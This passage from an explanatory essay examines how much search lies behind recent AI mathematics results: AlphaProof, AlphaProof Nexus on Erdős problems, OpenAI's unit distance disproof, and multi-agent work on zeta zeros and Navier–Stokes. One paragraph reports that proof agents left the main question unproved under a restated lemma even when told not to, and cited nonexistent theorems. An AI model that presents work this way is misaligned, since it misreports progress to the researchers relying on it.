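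$$Q(s,a) + c(s)\,\pi(a|s)^{1/\tau}\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{N(s,a)+1}.$$

$Q$ is high when the proof seems nearly complete. It is about 0.91 if ten tactics seem to remain and 0.55 if sixty do. $N$ is the number of times the search has tried each tactic, so the second term is larger for tactics tried less often. The weight $c(s)$ grows slowly with the number of visits, and $\pi$ is the probability the network assigns to the tactic.

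When a goal splits into subgoals, the program works first on the unproved one that looks hardest. This saves effort because proofs of the easier subgoals are useless if the harder one turns out to be impossible to prove.

With the published setting of $\tau = 200$, $\pi$ has almost no effect on the formula. If the network rates one tactic a hundred times as likely as another, the likelier tactic gets a bonus only about 2% larger. Besides estimating values, the network influences the search mainly by choosing the six tactics that enter the tree. The program doesn't add six more at a state until it has visited that state about 2,150 times. A search of a few hundred simulations can therefore succeed only if, at every step of the proof, the network's six suggestions include a useful tactic out of a practically unlimited number. Choosing among the six is still a large task, since a ten-step proof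 with six options per step has about 60 million possible sequences.

Some of the search also happens inside the tactics. One of AlphaProof's published proofs is for a 2020 Olympiad problem, which asks for a proof that

$$(a+2b+3c+4d)\,a^a b^b c^c d^d < 1$$

when $a \ge b \ge c \ge d > 0$ and the four numbers add up to 1. The proof has only two main steps. The first applies a standard inequality between weighted averages. The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic procedure that multiplies known inequalities together and looks for a combination that proves the goal, and gives it hints that include the cubes of $a-b$, $b-c$ and $c-d$. The network chose the inequality and the hints, and a conventional algorithm found the combination.

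### How search produces training data

Before learning from its own proofs, the network trained on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 pairs of states and tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of human-written proofs. That is very little data, so to get more problems, the researchers used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. The translator's first attempt was right for only 60% of 50 Olympiad test problems. The mistakes did limited harm because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

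A central program then repeatedly chose a statement and randomly assigned AlphaProof to prove or disprove it. The program prioritised statements that AlphaProof had not yet tried or could solve only some of the time. Each search was initially limited to 250 simulations, and the limit rose to as many as 16,000 after repeated failures. The network trained only on the steps of proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. Search found proofs that the network would have been unlikely to write on its own, and training made the network more likely to suggest their steps in later searches.

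This stage took about 80,000 days of computing on a TPU, one of Google's AI chips, and the translation took another 100,000. As training went on, AlphaProof needed far less search to reach the same score. The final version solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations, a rate early versions could not reach even with vastly more.

### Training for one problem

When tree search fails on a problem, AlphaProof cannot simply train on its attempts, because it learns only from successful proofs and has none. TTT-Discover can train on a single problem because its evaluators give partial credit. AlphaProof's alternative, test-time reinforcement learning, creates related problems that it has a better chance of solving:

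1. Gemini writes variants of the target problem in Lean, such as special cases, generalizations, analogous problems and lemmas that might help. Another program makes systematic small changes to the target's assumptions and goals.
2. Promising variants, for example those whose text is very similar to the target, become the starting points for further variants. After up to 15 rounds, there are hundreds of thousands.
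3. A copy of the trained network works through the variants and the target in the same loop as before, learning from every proof or disproof it finds.
4. The loop stops working on the problem once AlphaProof proves the target.

The target stays in the collection throughout, so AlphaProof keeps returning to it with a network that has learned from the variants.

Test-time reinforcement learning is explicit search, because AlphaProof generates variants of a problem and trains on them only after receiving that problem. Within that search, the training closely resembles amortization, with the variants as the family of related problems. But nobody wants proofs of the variants, so a single answer has to justify all the compute used for training.

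It would be misleading to call this a replacement for search, then, but it does change how the search remembers what it has found.

Tree search stores its results in the tree, where they help only if the search reaches the same state again, while test-time training stores them in the network's weights, so a trick that works on one variant of the target problem can help in a different state of the target. In the simple model of search, where each try succeeds with probability $p$, a longer tree search adds more tries at the same $p$, and test-time reinforcement learning is meant to raise $p$.

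The benchmark results partly reflect some ordinary amortization. Hubert and colleagues trained the network on variants of many target problems at once, so what it learned from one target's variants could help with another.

### What more computing achieved

The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* gives AlphaProof's results by subject on formal-imo, a collection of 258 past Olympiad problems that excludes geometry.

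| Average budget per problem | Compute, relative to the smallest | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, tree search | 1 | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, tree search | 360 | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days, test-time training | 36,000 | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days, test-time training | 360,000 | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 58.3% |

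The largest compute budget is 360,000 times the smallest. With it, AlphaProof solved half of the algebra problems and 60% of the number theory problems that it had left unsolved with the smallest budget, but only a tenth of the combinatorics problems. In the simple model, 360,000 times as many tries make up for about 18 missing bits. Most of these combinatorics problems must have been missing more than that, or needed a step that the network would almost never generate. Training data may be part of the reason. On the test set of Olympiad problems, the translator got 81% of algebra problems right but only 33% of combinatorics problems, so AlphaProof probably had fewer good combinatorics problems to train on.

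The scores at two TPU-minutes indicate how much the network had learned before it saw these problems, though they also include some search. On 189 university-level problems from the Putnam competition, AlphaProof solved 27.9% with the same compute, while the best earlier system in the comparison had solved 5.3%. Judging by the result with 300 simulations, the search behind the 33.2% in the table probably took a few hundred, each testing up to six tactics. The published results include no score for the network without search, so the 44.8% in algebra is best treated as an upper limit on what the network could solve alone.

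It is also hard to tell how much of the later improvement came from retraining, because the reported tree searches stop at 12 TPU-hours and test-time training starts at a hundred times that budget. Each tenfold increase in tree-search compute added about 4 percentage points on the Olympiad problems. If that trend had continued, tree search alone would have solved about 52% at 50 TPU-days and 56% at 500, close to the 53.9% and 58.3% that test-time training achieved. The same calculation for the Putnam problems gives 48% and 53%, compared with 45.5% and 56.1% for test-time training.

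Extending the trend this far assumes that the gains from tree search continue, but they may well level off. Hubert and colleagues say that retraining often solves problems that more tree search alone would not. Still, these figures don't establish that retraining beats a tree search that uses the same amount of compute.

### The 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof became known for its performance at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Some of the problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro guess 500 answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each guess. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

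AlphaProof proved the right answers to all three problems after two to three days of test-time training on each. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours for the whole competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

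Newer systems beat this result within a year. The blog post *AlphaProof at the IMO* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think and an OpenAI system both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

### From competitions to open problems

Olympiad problems have known solutions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to attempt open problems. The team ran it on all 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators that were available in a public collection of Lean statements. It solved nine (2.5%), including two questions that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures that Gemini had selected from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), partly because they looked suitable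 for automated proof.

Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting the failed attempts. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

In AlphaProof Nexus, Gemini writes a sketch of a proof in Lean and marks each gap with the word `sorry`. AlphaProof then tries to fill the gaps, usually with no more than 400 simulations for each. The two worked together on Erdős problem 125, which concerns the sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the share of whole numbers that are such sums, counting up from zero, always stays above some positive level. Gemini decided that it does not. In one session, AlphaProof proved three of the four lemmas in Gemini's sketch but not the central one. Gemini broke that lemma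 into smaller ones, about powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide and the gaps between sums near them. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything that remained.

The full system has ten such agents that share a collection of sketches and build on one another's work, as in AlphaEvolve. Lean cannot grade unfinished sketches, so a cheaper Gemini model ranks them, seven at a time, and the program turns the rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. These ratings can be wrong, but they only affect which sketches the agents work on next, and Lean still checks the final proof.

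### How much of the machinery was necessary?

After solving the nine Erdős problems, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried them again with simpler systems. The most basic one had no AlphaProof and no shared collection of sketches. Independent copies of Gemini edited a Lean file, read the error messages and left notes for their next session. With 100 attempts per problem, this system solved all nine.

The full system cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic one on two of the harder problems, including problem 125, but about twice as much on the others. The comparison also favoured the full system because it included only problems that system had solved. The researchers did not run the basic system on the other 344 problems, so it might have solved some that the full system missed.

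AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of the nine problems, even with about 64 TPU-hours on each, which would cost about $140 per problem at the price the researchers used. They did not use test-time training, so AlphaProof was not at full strength. At the same price, 50 TPU-days of test-time training would cost about $2,600 per problem, and 500 TPU-days would cost about $26,000.

The basic system also failed on all nine problems when the researchers replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with either of two smaller Gemini models, again with 100 attempts per problem. Giving one of the smaller models access to AlphaProof didn't help. The loop and the evaluator were the same, so the smaller models failed because their proposals were worse. A strict evaluator and many attempts are not enough if the model is too unlikely to propose the right ideas.

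A better prior made the specialized tree search unnecessary on these problems. The basic system still searches, though, so the experiment does not show that Gemini could have solved them without any search.

Lean's feedback cannot show whether a formal statement matches the question someone meant to ask. For problem 125 and one other, AlphaProof Nexus first found proofs that used a different meaning of "density" from the intended one. Maintainers of the problem list then clarified the wording, and the system solved the corrected versions too.

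AI agents can now write formal proofs on a much larger scale. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* that agents called AlphaProof Code wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. Length alone therefore doesn't explain why most Erdős problems remain out of reach.

When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of the failed attempts, they often found that the agent had left unproved a single lemma that restated the original question in slightly different words. The agent did this even when told not to. In other attempts, it relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist. Lean could confirm every other step of such a sketch, but the agent still had no idea how to prove the main step.

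## Did a reasoning model solve the unit distance problem without a search procedure?

On 20 May, two days before Google announced the nine Erdős problems that AlphaProof Nexus had solved, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a much more famous conjecture of Erdős's. OpenAI describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor "scaffolded to search through proof strategies". Alon and colleagues, the mathematicians who checked and simplified the proof, add that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot".

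The reasoning model wrote a chain of thought before it answered the unit distance problem, and in it the model tried and dropped a great many ideas. The result therefore doesn't show that learned intuition alone answered a famous open question.

### Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart along a line have 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid has 12 (an example from MAA's *AI Solves an 80 Year Old Erdos Problem*). A large square grid has about $2n$ such pairs, because most points are one unit away from four others.

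A finer grid does better, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains. If the spacing is 1/5, a point has 12 neighbours at distance 1, because $5^2$ is both $0^2+5^2$ and $3^2+4^2$. If the spacing is $1/\sqrt{65}$, it has 16, because 65 is both $1^2+8^2$ and $4^2+7^2$. But a finer grid needs more points before most of these neighbours fall inside it. On a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs and $1/\sqrt{65}$ only 912.

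By choosing the best spacing for each $n$, Erdős got about

$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs for some constant $C$. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of pairs is eventually below $n^{1+\varepsilon}$. He offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper bound, which dates from 1984, is a constant times $n^{4/3}$.

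OpenAI's model proved the conjecture false by showing that, for some fixed $\delta > 0$, there are arbitrarily large sets of $n$ points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at unit distance. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The factor $n^{0.014}$ grows slowly, reaching 1,000 only when $n$ is about $10^{214}$.

### The new construction

The Gaussian integers are the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. They form a square grid in the plane. Some ordinary primes split into two factors there, for example $5=(2+i)(2-i)$. Dividing one factor by the other gives

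$$\frac{2+i}{2-i}=\frac{3+4i}{5},$$

which has length one and is one of the 12 directions on the grid with spacing 1/5. With $t$ such primes, one can choose for each prime which factor goes on top, so there are $2^t$ combinations. But the primes all have to be different, so they get larger, and the grid must be fine enough for their product. As a result, $\log n$ grows like $t \log t$, and $2^t$ is less than any fixed power of $n$.

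The disproof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. A number field consists of the ordinary fractions together with the solutions of some polynomial equation, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its numbers. In a suitable field of degree $2d$, a single prime can split into $d$ pairs of factors, which gives $2^d$ combinations. Erdős used more and more primes in a fixed field, while the new proof uses fields of higher and higher degree with the primes fixed. Both the number of directions and the number of points, $n$, then grow exponentially in $d$, so the number of directions is a fixed power of $n$.

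There is one complication, which is that not every combination of factors corresponds to an actual number in the field. The combinations fall into at most $H^d$ classes, where $H$ doesn't depend on $d$. With $t$ primes there are $2^{td}$ combinations, so some class contains at least

$$\left(\frac{2^t}{H}\right)^d$$

of them, and dividing its members by one fixed member gives actual numbers. If $2^t$ is larger than $H$, there are still exponentially many directions. The last step is to cut a piece out of a grid in $2d$ dimensions and project it onto the plane. Number theorists already knew how to construct suitable fields, but nobody had expected them to matter for this problem.

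A FunSearch-style search over arrangements of points would probably have rejected this idea. Understanding AI shows a small, similar arrangement with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while an ordinary grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. An evaluator that counted unit distances in sets of this size would have scored the grid higher.

### A dozen ideas that failed

OpenAI also published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a document of about 420,000 characters. It is the best available record of how the model reached the proof. Because it is a rewritten summary of the raw text, it can't show how long the model spent on each step, and it may leave out failures or make the reasoning look tidier than it was.

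In the early part, the model repeatedly proposes a way to get more neighbours per point and compares it with Erdős's grid by a rough calculation. Here are twelve of the ideas it dropped, in the order in which they first appear:

1. Placing separate copies of a good arrangement side by side. The number of neighbours per point stays the same, while the number needed to beat the conjecture rises with $n$.
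2. Taking $d$ arrows of length one and using the sums of all $2^d$ subsets as points, like a hypercube flattened onto the plane. Each point has $d$ obvious neighbours, which is only $\log_2 n$.
3. Using the directions to the corners of a regular polygon with $m$ sides, known as roots of unity. A grid that contains them needs nearly $m$ dimensions (fewer by a factor of at most about $\log\log m$), so each point has barely more than $\log n$ neighbours.
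4. Using powers of the single number $(3+4i)/5$. The first $m$ powers need a grid with spacing $1/5^m$, and that grid has only $4(2m+1)$ directions of length one.
5. Adding $\sqrt2$ to the grid. The number $a+b\sqrt2+ci$ has length one only if $ab=0$ and $a^2+2b^2+c^2=1$, which leaves the four directions of the ordinary grid.
6. Replacing every point with a cluster of points. Two circles cross at most twice, so two points in a cluster can share at most two neighbours.
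7. Copying the pattern from a finite field, a number system with only $q$ elements. Its plane has $q^2$ points with about $q$ neighbours each, or about $n^{3/2}$ pairs. The equations carry over to complex coordinates but not to real ones, where $n^{3/2}$ pairs would break the 1984 bound.
8. Adding one extra number $z$ to the grid, chosen so that many combinations have length one. Each combination puts $z$ on a particular circle, and two circles already leave at most two possible values.
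9. Using shifted copies of the same grid. A circle through three grid points has a centre with rational coordinates, so the count is again like Erdős's.
10. Using units, which are whole numbers of a field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of the field. In certain fields, this would beat the conjecture if enough of the units were small, but the model could not show that they were.
11. Adding together several rotated grids. The numbers of points multiply, while the numbers of neighbours only add.
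12. Multiplying $k$ fractions of the form $(T+ia)/(T-ia)$. This gives $2^k$ directions, but $\log n$ grows like $k^2\log k$, so Erdős's grid does better.

The model also tried to prove the conjecture. For example, it worked out that a theorem of Larry Guth and Nets Katz on repeated distances would limit the number of pairs to about $n^{3/2}\sqrt{\log n}$, which is weaker than the 1984 bound.

The model considered separate copies at least six times and finite fields at least four times, and rejected them for much the same reasons each time. Some of this repetition may come from the rewriting. If not, the model was searching without keeping good track of what it had already tried.

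### The winning idea, rejected twice

The model turned to number fields quite early. It had found that any finite arrangement can be redrawn using only solutions of polynomial equations, though perhaps of enormous degree. At first the enormous degree seemed only an obstacle to proving the conjecture, but then it seemed a possible source of counterexamples.

Two pages later, the model reached the main idea of the proof, a fixed prime that splits into many factors in a field of high degree. It tested the idea with the prime 2 and found that each point would have about $n$ neighbours. It wrote "That cannot be right", because the 1984 bound allows only about $n^{1/3}$. It inferred that the size of the numbers involved must lower the count in a way it had not included, and moved on. About twenty pages later, it returned to the idea, estimated this effect, and dropped the idea again.

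The breakthrough comes about a third of the way through. After failing again to get enough directions from units, the model turns to fractions $\alpha/\bar\alpha$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the complex conjugate of $\alpha$. In the right kind of field, such a fraction has length one in every one of the $d$ complex coordinates that describe it. The size of $\alpha$ cancels, so most of the loss the model had expected doesn't occur. Three paragraphs later, the model begins a paragraph with "Suppose optimistically" and assumes a field in which a fixed prime splits completely into factors that are all actual numbers. Its estimate for the extra exponent is now $\log 2/\log p$, which is below 1/3 for any prime $p$ above 8, so the 1984 bound rules out only the smallest primes.

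From there, the model mostly repaired one construction. Its assumption that enough combinations of factors would be actual numbers turned out to be unjustified, which led it to the argument about classes. Fields built in the obvious way might not have the right kind of conjugation, so it started from fields of real numbers and added $i$ afterwards. Choosing the primes before the field could make the number of classes grow too fast, so it reversed the order. It still sometimes returned to old dead ends, including finite fields. The number theorist Arul Shankar, who read the chain of thought for Alon and colleagues, also had the impression that the model changed direction quickly until it had the crucial idea, then worked methodically.

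### How often does the model succeed?

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. With the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI. If each full attempt counts as one try in the simple model of search, $p$ is about 0.5 and a success takes two attempts on average, so the proof was not a rare accident.

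OpenAI chose this problem for the measurement because the model had already solved it, so the figure can't predict success on other open problems. The original run was part of an evaluation on a collection of Erdős problems. Daniel Litt, another of the mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. This is also a form of search, over questions instead of answers. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that a published success does not show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs.

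Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that GPT-5.5, a weaker model, could also disprove the conjecture if given a small hint. Completing the proof from a hint may therefore take much less ability than finding it from scratch.

### Why experts had not found it

Gowers at first misheard the news and thought that the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof. He thought a proof would probably have needed a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky". He added that he wasn't claiming this had happened.

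Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says that to solve this one, a mathematician would have had to spend a lot of time on it, try seriously to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know the relevant theory. If, purely for illustration, one mathematician in ten met each condition independently, only one in 10,000 would meet all four. Bloom credits the model's success to its superhuman patience and its familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

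Patience mattered because the early signs were discouraging. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick another number field, keep it fixed, and take more and more points. This gives the same main estimate as Erdős's grid for every field. A mathematician who tried fields of degree 4, 6 and 8 would see no improvement from one to the next (no partial credit, in FunSearch's terms), and so would have no reason to let the degree grow.

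Jacob Tsimerman came close to finding the proof. He had briefly looked for a counterexample using many different fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree increase, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. He suggests that AI systems may have an advantage because they can work on such difficult approaches for longer without getting overwhelmed. Scientific American similarly says that people would be unlikely to pursue such a tedious approach without some hint of success.

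The experts' judgment was reasonable given what they knew. Nobody had improved on the grid in nearly 80 years, and in 2023 Alon and two co-authors had proved the conjecture for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Gowers also expected a proof eventually because the conjecture implies a result about distinct distances that Guth and Katz have essentially proved, although a false conjecture can also imply a true result.

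Experience can therefore make a prior worse on the questions that stay open. If most experts share a wrong expectation, they work on the same wrong branch, and more work of the same kind hardly helps. Wood believes that the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one, but they had no reason to look. One remedy is to reserve some effort for options that seem unpromising, as AlphaProof does when it assigns statements at random to be proved or disproved.

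The reasoning model also had this problem. It twice rejected the idea that eventually worked, and succeeded because it came back to it. In the simple model, if an evaluator accepts the right candidate only with probability $r$, the average number of tries rises from $1/p$ to $1/(pr)$. Accepting it one time in three, as happened here, would triple that number.

### Search or judgment?

Under the narrow definition of "without search", where a system tests no candidates after receiving the question, the model clearly did search. It proposed constructions, tested them by calculation and dropped those that failed. The failures also influenced what it tried next, since it turned to fractions after units had failed. OpenAI's statement that the model had no scaffold for searching is compatible with this, because the model generated and tested candidates within its own text.

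Still, the search seems to have been small. If the model considered 64 different ideas, that would make up for only six missing bits, compared with about 20 for FunSearch's million programs. Hardly any of the ideas were silly, and the right one came up within the first ten pages. Shankar notes that the model spent most of its effort on counterexamples, although most experts believed the conjecture. He thinks this reflects some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions. In much of the later text, the model repairs one long argument, which takes many steps but few competing hypotheses.

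However, 64 is only a guess, and the raw chain of thought may contain far more failed ideas than the summary does. If it contains thousands, I would read the evidence differently.

### Tests that could separate them

One test is how the success rate changes with the token budget. Suppose the model has a constant chance of finding the right idea in each stretch of text, and half of all runs succeed at the full budget. Then about 29% should succeed at half the budget and 16% at a quarter. If the model instead finds the right approach early and mainly needs tokens to work it out, the success rate should stay near zero until the budget is large enough for the whole argument, and then rise steeply.

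Researchers could also measure the model's prior directly by asking it many times to name the most promising approach, without letting it reason first, and counting how often it suggests fixed primes in fields of growing degree. A rate of one in five would mean that learned judgment supplied most of the answer, while a rate of one in 100,000 would mean that the written search did.

In a third experiment, researchers could delete the failed attempts from the chain of thought, let the model continue from just before the breakthrough, and see whether it still finds the proof as often. An unchanged success rate would mean the failed attempts probably contributed little, while a lower one would mean the model was learning from them.

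These experiments need a model trained before May 2026, because the proof may be in the training data of newer ones. Fresh problems avoid this difficulty. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems with a default budget of $300 per problem for each AI system, which would allow comparisons at a fixed cost. But the benchmark requires formal proofs, so a system could produce the right idea and still fail because it couldn't formalise the argument.

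## How much search went into the largest AI proofs of 2026?

The model that solved the unit distance problem searched within a single chain of thought. Three other results of 2026 came from larger efforts. In August, Anthropic's Claude improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. In September, OpenAI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. All three proofs have Lean versions. Most of the figures for the first two results come from Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

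| | Zeta zeros | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,000 brief ones, then about 60 | About 10,000 in the successful group | Not published |
| Time | About 38 hours for the second session | 88 hours | About six weeks |
| Output tokens | 31 million | 130 billion | Not published |
| Known failures | 650 ideas, then 30 of the 60 agents | Not published | Not published |
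| Human part | Encouragement and requests for new ideas | Choosing problems and redirecting agents | Choosing the approach |

### Zeta zeros

The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The zeros that matter for the primes lie in a vertical strip of the complex plane, and the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that they all lie on the line down the middle. Over decades, mathematicians had raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line to 41.6%, and Claude raised it to 67.2%.

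Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found*, which Claude wrote from its own logs, describes what appears to be the same session. About 1,000 short-lived agents left a list of 106 ideas that had passed their first tests. When Claude reread the list at the start of the second session, it judged that every idea was a known theorem, an equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis, a finite numerical check or a near-tautology. After that, Claude used the list mainly to stop new agents from repeating old ideas.

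In the second session, Claude wrote briefs for about 60 subagents, separate copies of the model that could see only their brief and the files it named. Claude usually required a control case, a function that resembles the zeta function but for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. An argument that works equally well for the control must contain a mistake, because it would prove something false. This evaluator takes little work to apply and eliminates bad ideas quickly, though an idea that passes may still be wrong. Whenever a subagent claimed to have proved a theorem, Claude sent the proof to other subagents and told them to find the error.

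Anthropic sorts the subagents into two that developed the key ideas, 13 that contributed ideas to those two, 30 that tried and failed to find new ideas, 13 that checked arguments and two that helped write the paper. The second category overstates the help the two successful agents received. In Claude's more detailed account, six of those 13 did work that was useful to the paper but outside the main proof, and the other seven produced separate results or tools. Sumner interrupted two of the 30 failed agents after two minutes, before they ran.

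Sumner supplied no mathematics that ended up in the proof. Anthropic describes his messages as mostly encouragement, such as "keep going". He also suggested starting points for three attempts, which all failed. After almost a day of negative results, he asked for more ideas, and that request led directly to the route that worked. Sumner therefore decided that the search should continue, although he didn't choose the route.

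### From a dead end to a theorem

The successful route uses quadratic forms, such as $x^2+y^2-z^2$, which has two positive squares and one negative. One can calculate one such form, named after André Weil, from either the primes or the zeros of the zeta function. Each zero on the line adds a positive square, and each pair of zeros off the line adds one positive and one negative. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if negative squares never appear.

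One subagent had tried to build a related space in which negative squares would be impossible, and had instead found dozens to hundreds of them. Claude did nothing with this failure for twelve hours. After Sumner asked for more ideas, it proposed turning the obstacle to use. An upper limit on the number of negative squares, calculated from the primes, would also limit the number of zeros off the line. It gave this idea to a subagent called E2, whose work Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) records minute by minute:

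- 21:29. E2 receives its brief.
- 22:18. Before running any calculations, it argues that the number of negative squares is zero in every range where anyone can compute it. The number therefore reveals nothing about zeros off the line, and the planned route is closed.
- 22:31. It starts building a numerical test anyway, with an extra column for the share of squares that are provably positive.
- 23:33. The test finds no negative squares.
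- 23:48. E2 writes out a different argument, which counts the positive squares.
- 00:48. It lists the ways it could be wrong, starting with the worry that the result is too strong to be new.
- 01:03. It reports that at least half of the zeros lie on the line and asks for referees.

The new argument needs only the matrix $M$ of the form and a short inequality. If $M$ has a positive trace (the sum of its diagonal entries), then the number $k$ of positive squares satisfies

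$$k \ge \frac{(\operatorname{tr} M)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(M^2)}.$$

E2 could calculate both traces from the primes, and they make $k$ at least about three-quarters of the number of zeros. Suppose there are 100 zeros and $s$ of them are on the line. The others form $(100-s)/2$ pairs, so there are at most

$$s+\frac{100-s}{2}=50+\frac{s}{2}$$

positive squares. If there are at least 75, then $s$ is at least 50.

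Claude first responded to the argument with "my prior is that it's wrong" and sent it to three referees. One found a gap and suggested a fix. The next morning, another subagent thought for 91 minutes and found a stronger inequality, which raised the share from one-half to two-thirds. A checker that had not seen the subagent's proof then proved the inequality in two minutes, so finding the right statement was evidently much harder than proving it.

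Two successes among 58 working subagents would correspond to about five missing bits in the simple model of search, or between eight and nine if the 650 earlier ideas count as tries. Both figures are probably too low, because Anthropic's record leaves out the subagents' private reasoning. For about 37 minutes before E2 changed direction, there is almost no recorded output, so nobody can tell how many other ideas E2 rejected in that time.

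Subagents searched 54 papers to see whether the result was already known, two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied the proof, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper. But the search still failed at its original task. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* pointed out at the time that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a proof.

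### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions can develop a singularity, with speeds that grow without limit in finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that a fluid starting at rest can do so when a smooth force acts on it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that six of these prize problems had been open until then.

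OpenAI started on 1 September by giving a new internal model all six problems, along with a few other important questions. It divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate with each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two for proving smoothness and two for disproving it, and OpenAI assigned the proofs and the disproofs to different groups.

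Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They proved that a singularity can form there even without an outside force. This result led OpenAI to decide that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, so it moved agents there from the others and gave them the Euler solution. Later, it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from every group and put them into new prompts, one of which went to the group that found the proof. This way of sharing ideas between groups resembles FunSearch's islands. OpenAI also switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.

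The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent one another 2.7 million messages. They used about 4,200 times as many tokens as Claude did for the zeta zeros, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Converting the proof to Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

The whole effort used about 300 billion tokens, so about 170 billion went to other problems. It did not solve the other five prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. These failures are hard to interpret because OpenAI moved agents away from those problems before spending a comparable number of tokens on them.

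### Did the agents start from scratch?

They could build on a good deal of earlier work. Scientific American reports that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had worked out a possible route to a singularity over the previous few years. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, then used AI models to prove that a singularity can form in the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They announced this the night before OpenAI published its proof.

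Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this and said that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

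OpenAI also acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort. Its researchers had heard that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and only later realised that the rumour came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. The software developer Simon Willison suggests that knowing about an unpublished solution might now be enough to trigger a search costing millions of dollars. In Gowers's terms, the rumour was an inaccurate hint, and it affected how much OpenAI was willing to spend.

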